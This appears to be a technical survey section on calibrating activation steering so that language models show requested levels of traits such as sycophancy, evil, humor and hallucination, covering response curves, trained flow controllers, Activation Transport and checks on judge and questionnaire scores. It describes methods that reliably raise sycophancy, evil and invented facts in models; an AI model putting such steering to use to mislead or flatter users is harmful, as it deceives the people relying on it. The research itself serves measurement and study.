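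### Five levels on a curve

Suppose a researcher has answers at five equally spaced projections between a blunt and a flattering pole, and a judge gives them mean sycophancy scores of 10, 14, 40, 82 and 90. Two levels can't test the shape of a curve, so someone with only the poles would have to assume one, most likely a straight line:

| Position | Measured score | Straight line | Measured minus line |
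|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 30 | −16 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The scores rise at every step, so Spearman's correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.97, higher than most of those for Big5-Scaler, but the line is wrong by 10 to 16 points at all three middle levels. A correlation of 0.9 or more is therefore weak evidence for equal steps. The four steps here add 4, 26, 42 and 8 points, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 adds about ten times as much flattery, by the judge's scores, as moving from 0 to 0.25.

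### Fitting a curve that never falls

The simplest alternative is to join neighboring points with straight segments. At 0.375, halfway between the second and third levels, this predicts a score of (14 + 40) / 2 = 27, while the single line predicts 40.

Measurements are noisy, so the scores may be slightly out of order. Isotonic regression corrects this by finding the scores closest to the measurements, by squared error, that never fall as the position rises. If the first two levels had scored 14 and 11, it would replace both with their average, 12.5. If that average were still higher than the third score, it would average all three, and so on up the scale. Levels with more answers get more weight in the averages.

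This is reasonable for small reversals. In the previous section's example, with 20 questions and ten responses each, the standard error of a mean score was 4.6 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be noise. But if the last two levels had scored 90 and 60, isotonic regression would set both to 75 and hide what is probably a real decline. It would be better to measure more levels in that range and end the scale before the decline starts.

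An S-shaped curve is smoother and has fewer adjustable numbers than there are levels. For position *t*, this one fits the example well:

score = 9 + 82 / (1 + e^(−10.4(*t* − 0.548)))

The formula gives 9.3, 12.5, 40.0, 82.1 and 90.3 at the five levels. Its four parameters set the bottom of the curve, its height, its steepness and its midpoint. Fitting them to five measurements leaves one degree of freedom for checking the curve's shape. The joined segments leave none because they always pass through every point.

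Both curves therefore need to be tested on new questions without being refitted. Suppose the same five positions give scores of 12, 19, 44, 77 and 88 on the new questions. The joined segments are off by 2, 5, 4, 5 and 2 points, an average of 3.6. The S-shaped curve is off by an average of 4.1 points and the straight line by 5.6. The difference between two independent means, each with a standard error of 4.6, has a standard error of √2 × 4.6 = 6.5, so the errors of both curves could be noise. The line's largest error, 11 points at 0.25, is less likely to be noise but could still be chance.

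Measuring at a new level between the old ones is a better test. At 0.375, the segments predict a score of 27, the S-shaped curve 21 and the line 40. A measured score of 25 would be strong evidence against the line, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between the segments and the S-shaped curve.

If the levels come from prompts, the test should also use new wording. With a list of adjectives as long as that of Serapio-García and colleagues, one could fit the curve using half of them and test it with the other half. Otherwise the curve may only describe how the model responds to particular words, such as "talkative".

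A curve fitted to prompted answers converts projections into trait scores, but it may not work for steering. A prompt that puts the projection at 0.5 also changes the activation in many other directions, whereas steering to 0.5 moves it only along the trait direction, so the same projection can produce different text. Anyone who wants to control the trait by steering has to measure a second curve that relates steering strength to trait score.

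## Turning a requested trait level into a steering strength

To get a sycophancy score of 40, a researcher has to read the response curve in reverse to find the steering strength that produces it. Jin and colleagues tested this for seven traits in *Persona Dosing*. They trained a controller that can make a trait strong while the text stays coherent, then calibrated it to find the setting for each requested score.

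Earlier work also tried to produce intermediate levels. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) compared degrees expressed in words, such as "a little bit angry", with representation engineering at several strengths.

### A controller driven by a trait description

The controller is a small network that changes the activations after layer 20, while the language model processes the prompt and while it writes. The language model's weights stay fixed. The controller also receives a short description of the trait, which for humor includes "playfulness, jokes, puns, comic timing, absurdity". Changing the description is enough to switch from humor to sycophancy, so the same controller works for all seven traits.

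Plain steering adds the same vector to every activation. The controller instead computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which an activation should move, and updates it as the activation moves:

d*h*/d*t* = *v*(*h*, *t*, *c*)

Here *h* is the current activation, *t* is the time since the movement began and *c* is the trait description. The movement lasts for a flow time *T*, which is the steering strength. The controller approximates it with three straight steps, a technique called Euler's method:

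*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*T* / 3) × *v*(*h*ₖ, *kT* / 3, *c*), for *k* = 0, 1, 2

For a small example, let the activation have two entries, (*x*, *y*), and let the velocity be (1, *x*). With *T* = 1.5, each step lasts 0.5, and an activation that starts at (1, 0) moves as follows:

- step 1: (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)
- step 2: (1.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (1, 1.5) = (2, 1.25)
- step 3: (2, 1.25) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (2.5, 2.25)

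The path curves upward because the velocity changes along the way. Doubling *T* to 3 gives (4, 6), so the first entry moves twice as far and the second almost three times as far. If the velocity were the same vector *v* everywhere, the three steps would end at *h* + *Tv*, which is ordinary steering with strength *T*.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced the architecture in *Beyond Steering Vector* and trained it on about 16,000 concepts. They rated text from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, fluency and instruction following. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the controller in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.84 with one step and 1.02 with either three or ten, so three steps are enough. Prompting scored 0.76. The persona version hasn't been tested on unseen traits, since all seven of its traits were in its training data.

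### Training without requested scores

Jin and colleagues generated training examples by having each language model answer the 20 extraction questions for each trait under prompts that elicit the trait. They kept answers with a trait score of at least 50, drew 150 of these per trait, and added 200 examples of other concepts, for a total of 1,250. The controller then learned to make the language model produce these answers without the eliciting prompt. An extra term in the training objective discouraged the controller from using the same velocity for different concepts.

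During training, the flow time varied randomly between 0.5 and 2, but the target answer stayed the same. The training examples therefore didn't pair short flows with mild flattery and long flows with strong flattery. If anything, training rewarded the controller for producing the same answer regardless of flow time.

Intermediate levels appear anyway, because a flow time of 0 leaves the model unchanged and longer flows move the activation further. But training doesn't determine which flow time produces which level, so the response curve has to be measured. When Jin and colleagues later selected flow times for 22 requested scores in Llama-3.1-8B, nine were below 0.5 and four were above 2, outside the range used in training.

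### Using the response curve in reverse

Each trait has 20 evaluation questions, ten for calibration and ten for testing. In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues measured the mean trait score at 13 flow times from 0 to 3, with ten responses per question. They fitted the calibration scores with isotonic regression and joined the fitted points with straight lines. For a requested score *r*, they selected the smallest strength at which the fitted curve *ŝ* reaches it:

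*u*\*(*r*) = the smallest *u* for which *ŝ*(*u*) ≥ *r*

Here is an example with four strengths:

| Strength | Measured score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 28 |
| 1 | 26 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 62 |

The scores of 30 and 26 are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 28. A request for 45 falls between the fitted scores of 28 and 62. It is (45 − 28) / (62 − 28) = 17/34, or half, of the way up, so the strength is halfway between 1 and 1.5:

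1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

The fitted scores run from 8 to 62. The method rejects requests outside this range, such as 5 or 70, instead of extending the curve beyond the measurements.

Because of the flat stretch, raising the requested score from 28 to 29 doubles the selected strength, from 0.5 to about 1.01. Something similar happened with humor in Llama, where raising the requested score from 60 to 80 increased the selected flow time from 0.66 to 2.59. Choosing the smallest strength on a flat stretch makes sense, because a higher strength would risk making the text less coherent without increasing the trait.

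Where the score rises steeply with steering strength, a small error in the strength changes the score more. For sycophancy in Llama, the strengths for requested levels of 40 and 60 were 0.3834 and 0.5407, and the scores on the test questions were 27.6 and 65.4. The score rose by 38 points while the strength rose by only 0.16, so an error of 0.02 in the strength would change the score by about 5 points.

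A curve with 13 settings takes 13 × 10 × 10 = 1,300 responses per trait. The halving search that *Steer Like the LLM* uses for coherence could also find the strength that gives a requested trait score. Starting from a range of 0 to 3, seven halvings would narrow the range to about 0.02 and take 700 responses. That is fewer responses for a single request, but the search would have to start again for the next one, whereas a fitted curve can serve any number of requests.

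### How close the scores came

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of the seven traits, giving 28 targets per model. For each reachable target, they kept the selected setting fixed and generated ten responses to each of the ten test questions. The targeting error is the absolute difference between the requested score and the mean score of these responses.

| Model | Reachable targets | Mean targeting error | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 |
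|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 |

The scores for sycophancy were:

| Requested score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 | 12.9 | unreachable |
| 40 | 27.6 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| 60 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| 80 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

The scores in the second row came from the three settings given in the first section (0.3834, 1.1116 and 0.2952). Calibration brought the models' scores within 10 points of each other, but all three were below 40, and the models still differed in sycophancy at the same requested level.

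In every model, requesting a higher level of a trait always produced a higher mean score on the test questions, so the requested scores work at least as an ordinal scale. The spacing between scores was much less reliable for some traits, especially hallucination, where Qwen scored 55.6 when asked for 60 and 61.3 when asked for 80, and Llama scored 38.3 when asked for 20.

In Llama, low requested scores often produced too little of the trait. With a requested score of 20, apathy, humor, impoliteness and sycophancy all scored between 9 and 11. Trait scores may rise slowly at first and then steeply as steering strength increases. A straight line between two measured points would then overestimate the score, making the selected strength too low. All four selected strengths were below 0.5, where the only measured points were 0 and 0.25, so a finer grid in that range would be a good test of this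 explanation.

With so few questions, chance alone might also produce errors of about 5 or 6 points. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 points for questions and 15 for responses. With ten questions and ten responses to each, the standard error would be √(20² / 10 + 15² / 100) = 6.5 points, and two means from different sets of ten questions would differ by about 7 points on average. The real standard deviations may be smaller, but using more questions is probably the easiest way to reduce the targeting error.

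### Unreachable scores

A target score can be unreachable because the unsteered model already exceeds it. Jin and colleagues tested only flow times of zero or more, so they could increase a trait but not reduce it. Optimism had only one reachable target in each model, and hallucination in Gemma had none. A target can also be too high to reach, as when the controller couldn't raise Llama's evil score to 60.

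The mean targeting error covers only reachable targets, so it can make a limited controller look good. Gemma had the smallest error of the three models but could reach only half of the targets. A controller that could reach only one of 28 targets would have an error of zero if it hit that target exactly.

The definition of reachable uses only the trait score, so output at a reachable level may not be coherent. When the requested humor score was 80, Llama scored 79.3, but its coherence was only 68.4.

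### What the trained controller adds

Jin and colleagues measured how much of a trait the controller can produce by comparing it with other steering methods at a mean coherence of at least 75. The table shows the highest trait scores that met this threshold, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on general concepts | 13.3 | 46.2 | 42.7 |
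| First principal component | 18.5 | 31.4 | 40.3 |
| Logistic probe | 31.7 | 58.6 | 50.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41.9 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| Controller trained on personas | 75.1 | 82.3 | 86.0 |

The persona controller beat contrastive activation addition, the usual mean-difference method, by 33.2, 18.3 and 17.8 points. The first row shows that the flow architecture isn't enough by itself. In Llama, further training on persona answers raised the highest sycophancy score from 9.7 to 90.5.

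The results behind these averages differ between the models. In Llama, the controller did better on all seven traits. In Qwen, its average gain came entirely from evil, which the plain direction could hardly produce, and it did worse on average across the other traits. Contrastive activation addition was better on sycophancy by 2.7 points and on hallucination by 10.6. It also produced more optimism and humor in Qwen, and more hallucination, optimism and impoliteness in Gemma. The controller is therefore most useful when a plain direction fails, and the simpler method may be good enough for the other traits.

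This comparison did not include prompting. A system prompt asking for a sycophantic answer would have been a useful baseline because it is much easier to set up than a trained controller.

The highest scores in the table come from choosing the best setting on the same questions used to score it. On separate test questions, the advantage over contrastive activation addition was nearly as large, at 32.1, 17.0 and 16.8 points. Coherence carried over less well. In a later version of the Llama controller, the setting chosen for evil had a mean coherence of at least 75 on the calibration questions but only 63.9 on the test questions.

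### Calibrating a plain direction

Calibration needs only a setting and a measured response curve, so it should also work for contrastive activation addition. Jin and colleagues tested this in Qwen by calibrating the multiplier *α* with the same questions and fitting method. They requested four scores for each of three traits.

| Method | Reachable targets | Mean targeting error | Mean coherence |
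|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 9 of 12 | 8.2 | 76.5 |
| Persona controller | 11 of 12 | 6.2 | 86.3 |

The plain direction reached most of the targets with an error only 2 points larger. Much of the benefit of requesting a score therefore comes from calibration rather than the controller.

The two errors were measured on different sets of targets, so they don't show that the controller is more accurate. For example, one method might reach three easy targets with an error of 4 on each, while another reaches the same three with an error of 3 on each and also reaches a difficult target with an error of 15. The second method has the larger mean error, 6 against 4, although it is more accurate on every target they share.

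A separate comparison in Llama used the same 17 targets for both methods and three other models as judges. The difference in targeting error was not statistically significant under any judge's scores, but all three judges rated the controller's text as more coherent, by 12 to 16 points. The controller's advantage in coherence is therefore better supported than any advantage in targeting accuracy.

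The controller in the Qwen comparison had also received extra training. For the same three traits, the original controller had 10 reachable targets with a mean error of 7.3, much closer to the plain direction's results.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that plain directions can be calibrated in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They used a logistic probe's direction to control risk-taking in Llama-3.3-70B and measured the effect by the model's choices, without a judge. The model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens (the game's currency) and a 50% chance of a prize whose size varied. The switching point is the prize at which the model gambles half the time. A risk-neutral player would switch at 100 tokens. The unsteered model switched at about 125, so it was slightly cautious.

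Fan and colleagues searched for steering strengths that would put the switching point at various targets between about 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. They don't describe a test on other gambles, so it's unclear how well this precision transfers beyond this lottery.

Risk-taking was much harder to adjust with prompts. Describing the model as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" moved the switching point all the way down to 20 or 25 tokens. Including examples of risky and safe choices in the prompt didn't produce graded risk-taking either. Prompting worked better in another game, where the model had to accept or reject a share of 100 tokens. Changing the mix of examples gradually moved the smallest offer it would accept between about 10 and 40 tokens.

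Calibration was less accurate for creativity, which Fan and colleagues measured by asking for uses of a brick and having a judge score the answers from 1 to 10. A target of 3 gave a score of about 4.0 and a target of 9 gave about 8.2, so a six-point difference in the target produced a difference of only about 4.2 points in the score. A second calibration could correct some of this error. If scores rise in a straight line between these targets, requesting about 4.4 would give a score of 5. But no correction can produce a 9 if the direction can't make the answers that creative.

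### A new controller needs a new curve

Jin and colleagues later continued training the Qwen controller. With settings chosen on the calibration questions, its mean score for the three main traits rose from 78.7 to 93.7 on the test questions, while coherence stayed at about 82. Most of the gain came from the evil trait, whose score rose from 61.6 to 94.2.

The update also changed the response curves. For a sycophancy score of 60, the selected flow time fell from 1.4864 to 0.8745. Jin and colleagues didn't test the old flow time with the new controller, but the new controller scored 80.6 at a flow time of 1.1810 and 95.6 at 2. Someone who used the old curve to request a score of 60 would therefore probably get a score above 80.

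Since settings also differ between traits and models, a calibrated setting applies to one trait, one model and one version of the controller.

### Activation Transport

Calibration measures the effect of each steering strength, but the unit remains arbitrary. Another approach is to use a strength scale with a natural maximum. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Activation Transport, in which a strength of 0 leaves the activations unchanged and a strength of 1 moves them fully to where they would be in text with the desired concept.

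The method handles each entry of the activation separately. It collects the entry's values in ordinary texts and in texts with the concept, sorts both lists, and pairs the values by rank. It then fits a straight line to the pairs.

Suppose an entry has the values 1, 2 and 3 in ordinary texts and 5, 7 and 9 in texts with the concept. The line through the three pairs is

*T*(*a*) = 2*a* + 3

Here *a* is the entry's value and *T* is the transport map, not a flow time. Adding 5, the difference between the means, would turn 1, 2 and 3 into 6, 7 and 8. This matches the mean but leaves the values too close together. The fitted line matches both the mean and the spread.

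For partial transport, the method mixes the old value with the new one:

*a*′ = (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λT*(*a*)

With *λ* = 0.5, the value 2 becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier layers already steered, because a change at one layer affects the activations at the next.

They tested the method by making Gemma-2-2B write about seven concepts. A judge checked each text for the concept, and the median probability that it was present peaked at 0.87, at a *λ* of about 1. At higher strengths, the concept became weaker and the text quickly deteriorated. The best strength was about 2.5 for adding the mean difference and about 5 for inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads.

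A strength of 1 also gave the best results for reducing toxicity and increasing truthfulness. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama-3-8B. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 26.0% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% in Llama. Adding the mean difference reduced toxicity equally well, so the main benefit of transport is that the same setting works for different tasks.

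This is convenient, but *λ* measures a fraction of the distance between two sets of activations rather than an amount of a trait. Moving half the distance doesn't necessarily produce half the sycophancy, for the same reason that interpolating between two opposite prompts doesn't. The endpoint also depends on the example texts, so milder sycophantic examples would change what *λ* = 1 means. Reaching a sycophancy score of 40 still requires a response curve that plots the score against *λ*.

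*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength as the model runs. It finds that the natural maximum of 1 no longer applies with this method, and it uses strengths of around 2.

Two other methods also standardize the control without measuring a score for each setting:

- *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds the range of strengths over which each vector is effective and relabels its ends −1 and 1. In one example, −0.6 becomes −1 and 0.5 becomes 1. This prevents a setting of 1 from being far too strong for one trait and weak for another, but the maximum could still be a score of 50 for one trait and 95 for another.
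- Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, choose a target for the projection. At each layer, their controller measures how far the activation is from the target and adjusts the push accordingly. Activations with different starting projections therefore end up close to the same one, but it takes a separate measurement to find out which trait score belongs to that projection.

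### An average of 40 can hide extreme answers

A requested score in *Persona Dosing* sets only the mean across answers. For a sycophancy score of 40, calibration therefore treats a model whose answers are all mildly flattering as equal to one whose answers are extremely flattering 40% of the time and not flattering at all otherwise.

A single answer can score far from the mean. When the requested humor score was 40, Gemma's mean score on the test questions was 40.0, but one answer, an explanation of encryption that begins "Okay, buckle up, buttercup", scored 83.8. An answer to the same question with a requested score of 60 scored lower, at 69.4.

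For hallucination, intermediate answers may not exist for some questions. Jin and colleagues asked Llama about the techniques in a painting that Leonardo da Vinci never made. At requested scores of 20, 40 and 60, Llama answered that the painting wasn't real, and its answers scored 0.7, 0.0 and 29.7. At 80, it described the painting's materials and dimensions, and the answer scored 99.8. These are single examples, but they suggest that a higher request may partly work by making the model invent facts on more questions, instead of making every answer a little less accurate.

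Matching the requested level on average may be fine for an experiment on how users react to sycophancy across hundreds of conversations, but a user who sets a tutor's humor to 40 will notice if every third answer is full of jokes. Plotting the individual scores at each setting would show how much the responses vary, without requiring any additional responses.

The responses were also limited to 256 tokens. A setting that gives a mean score of 40 in a first reply may give a different score after twenty turns, when the context includes the model's own earlier flattery.

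### Editing each answer toward a target

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, try to give every answer the requested score. Their objective is to minimize the average squared distance between an answer's score *R* and the target *τ*, which splits into two parts:

average of (*R* − *τ*)² = (mean of *R* − *τ*)² + variance of *R*

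Calibrating the mean corrects the average score but not the spread of scores around it. Suppose the target is 40 and a model's answers score 100 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The mean is correct, but the average squared distance from the target is 0.4 × 60² + 0.6 × 40² = 2,400, so a typical answer misses by √2,400 ≈ 49 points.

The method corrects an answer before it is finished, so it needs an estimate of the final score. Zhang and colleagues train a small network, the value function, to predict this score from the activation at the current token. A separate reward model scores only finished answers. The value function is trained on a mixture of these scores and its own predictions at later tokens, a technique called temporal-difference learning.

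While the language model writes, the method compares the predicted score *V*(*h*) with the target and changes the activation to reduce the difference:

*h* ← *h* − *α*∇(*V*(*h*) − *τ*)²

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the squared difference increases fastest, and *α* is the step size. Suppose the value function is *V* = 0.2*x* + 0.1*y*, the activation is (1, 2) and the target is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted score is 0.4, and the gradient is

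2 × (0.4 − 0.6) × (0.2, 0.1) = (−0.08, −0.04)

With a step size of 2, the activation becomes (1.16, 2.08) and the predicted score rises to 0.44. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the method stops when the prediction is close enough to the target. If the prediction is too high, the same formula lowers it. The steering strength therefore varies between answers, whereas a calibrated setting uses the same strength for every answer.

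Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, rather than on personality traits. Each answer had a target score from 0 to 4 for each quality and counted as a success only if it matched all five. They included only answers that had missed the target without steering. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with distances summed over the five qualities.

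| Task and targets | Success with prompting | Success with editing | Distance without steering | Distance with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| General questions: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 6.6% | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| Programming: 3 on all five | 6.8% | 17.5% | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Programming: 2 on all five | 6.1% | 30.7% | 2.95 | 1.95 |

Editing had a higher success rate than every alternative in all of these tests, but most answers still missed the target. The criterion is strict, since an answer with an independent 60% chance of matching each score would match all five only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain why editing barely brought the average answer closer to the target for general questions, where the distance fell by only about 1% (first row).

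One likely reason is that the method stops when the *predicted* score matches the target, and the prediction can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the value function is less accurate than the reward model it imitates. They also edit only the last layer, so no later layers can turn the change into a different plan for the answer.

The success rates aren't comparable with the targeting errors in *Persona Dosing*, because the qualities, scales and criteria all differ. But individual scores are harder to control than averages, because answers that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. The two methods could be combined, with a calibrated setting bringing the mean close to the target and a value function trained on sycophancy scores then correcting the answers that seem likely to miss it.

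## Checking the scores that the scale is built on

A sycophancy setting calibrated to 40 produces answers that average 40 when one particular judge scores them with one particular rubric. If that judge scores politeness as flattery, the setting partly controls politeness. Testing the setting on new questions won't reveal the error, because the same judge scores those answers too. Researchers therefore have to compare the scores with other evidence, such as another judge's scores, human ratings or what the model does in a task.

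### A second judge and a reworded rubric

A second judge can check the first judge's scores by scoring the existing answers. Suppose the first judge gives four sets of answers mean sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the second gives them 35, 50, 65 and 80. The scores correlate perfectly, but a setting that scores 40 with the first judge scores 50 with the second. This disagreement is harmless if researchers always name the judge. Disagreement is more serious if the judges rank the answers differently, because no conversion between their scales can fix that.

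The rubric needs the same check. Rewording it without changing its meaning should leave the scores almost unchanged. Changing its definition of the trait shows how much the scores depend on that definition. An answer that praises the user warmly and then corrects their mistake scores high if the rubric defines sycophancy as flattery, but low if it defines sycophancy as agreeing at the expense of accuracy.

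Judges can also share a bias, in which case a second judge won't expose it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared a panel of three judge models from different companies with 151 human raters. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. For the number of disclaimers, the correlations were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.41, so the judges seem to have relied more than people did on length in particular.

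### Human ratings in the middle of the scale

Several persona-vector studies compare their judge with people, but often only on easy cases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people 30 pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 for evil and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 28 pairs and the other on 29. Izawa and colleagues also used pairs with widely separated scores, one above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30.

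These tests show that the judge can tell a strong trait from a weak one, which is enough for extracting a direction. They are only weak evidence that people would also give about 40 to an answer the judge scores at 40. For example, a judge that squared the human score and divided by 100 would order every pair correctly, but people would give about 63 to an answer it scored at 40.

Feng and colleagues ran a more useful test. Three human experts rated 20 responses per trait from 1 to 5, using the judge's rubric and without knowing the steering strengths. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the judge's, and a second judge from another company did equally well. The average scores were nearly identical, at 3.28 for each judge and 3.29 for the experts. Even with a correlation of 0.91, the judge can still misjudge single answers. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of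 1.2, the typical error is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.91²) = 0.5 points, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging over many answers reduces this error, unless the judge always errs in the same direction.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) also report exact matches in *ActTraitBench*. Four people rated 200 answers from humans and models on a five-level scale. The judge chose the same level as the median human rating for 64% of answers and was at most one level off for 98.5%. This is good agreement, but one level on this scale equals 25 points on a 100-point scale, so the result doesn't establish that the judge can separate a 40 from a 50.

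People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) measured agreement on individual checklist items with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70 between the judge and each of three annotators, and 0.62 among the annotators. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) scores traits of chatbot users rather than of models. Its judge and human raters agreed more on the order of the scores than on the scores themselves. The sample was small, but disagreement about exact values is the kind that matters for calibration.

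For a calibrated scale, it would make sense to pick the same number of answers from each part of the range, say ten each from 0–20, 20–40 and so on, and compare the mean human rating with the mean judge score in each group.

### A model that agrees with everything

Questionnaires need no judge because the model rates itself by choosing a number, but that number can depend on how the prompt is written. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) gave models the same test questions in three equivalent prompts and got significantly different personality scores.

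Another problem is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Psychologists detect it with reversed items. "I am the life of the party" is a forward item for extraversion, and "I don't talk a lot" is a reversed one. An extravert agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a yes-sayer agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the bias with a simple model. On a scale from 1 to 5, with its midpoint at 3, let *F* be the average answer to the forward items and *R* the average answer to the reversed ones, before anyone flips them. Then

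- trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2
- bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | *F* | *R* | Score from forward items only | Score from reversed items only | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Slightly extraverted, tends to agree | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Slightly extraverted, unbiased | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

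The first model scores as maximally extraverted or maximally introverted, depending on which items the questionnaire contains. If equal numbers of items describe extraversion and introversion, it scores 3, which looks like an average personality even though its answers carry no information about extraversion.

Steering can cause the same confusion. If it turned the third model into the second, a questionnaire with only forward items would show extraversion rising by a full point, although only the tendency to agree had changed. A direction for sycophancy might do this. When a direction raises the scores for all five traits, as one of Kocielnik and colleagues' directions did, it is worth computing the trait and the bias separately at each steering strength.

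Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If traits drive the answers, respondents with a high *F* should have a low *R*. Depending on the trait, the correlation between *F* and *R* ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in models. For a correlation *ρ*, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*) / 2. For neuroticism, this gives (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% for models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% for people. Across all five traits, the share was 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

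Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Others leaned toward low numbers, so the bias isn't always agreement. Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a preference for the word "no" in English. Five models answered questions about mostly legal texts, and they said "no" more often when a neutral choice between two options was reworded as a yes/no question. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern.

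Bias can make a bad questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items of a scale agree with each other. On scales with few or no reversed items, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 for the models, which would normally count as very good. On balanced scales, agreement between items fell to about zero. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) likewise notes that a model that always answers positively will do well on some tests of consistency. All the models in that study did poorly when a negation reversed a question's meaning.

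Tasks with choices need the same precaution. If the risky option is always labeled B, a model that tends to pick the letter B will appear risk-seeking, so researchers should swap the labels in half of the questions.

Bias accounts for a large share of the score differences between unsteered models, most of which companies have trained to be similar assistants. Steering can produce much larger trait differences within one model, so bias may explain less of a response curve.

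Reversed items can also test a judge. The judge rates the same answer for flattery and for bluntness, and the two ratings should add up to 100 if the traits are exact opposites. If it gives 70 and 60, the formulas above, adapted to this scale, give a flattery score of 50 + (70 − 60) / 2 = 55 and a bias of (70 + 60) / 2 − 50 = 15. However, an answer can praise the user's taste and bluntly reject their plan, so a sum above 100 isn't always the judge's error.

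### The same questions in 250 orders

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) presents PERSIST, a test of whether personality scores are stable. The team gave 25 open-source models, with 1 to 685 billion parameters, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, and collected more than two million responses. In the main test, each model answered the same questions in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The team turned off random sampling, so only the question order should have changed.

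Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 7.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the improvement with size may be a ceiling effect, because larger models also gave more extreme answers, which have less room to vary.

Several changes that might have helped did not:

- Reasoning before answering made the answers vary more, apparently because the models found different justifications each time.
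- Rewriting the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.
- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, although it helped the four larger ones.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, which goes further than their evidence from questionnaire answers. They also analyzed the variability of single questions, while a trait score averages several. If nine questions had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. The errors may not be independent, since one early answer can influence all the later ones, but a trait score is probably more stable than the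 individual answers it averages.

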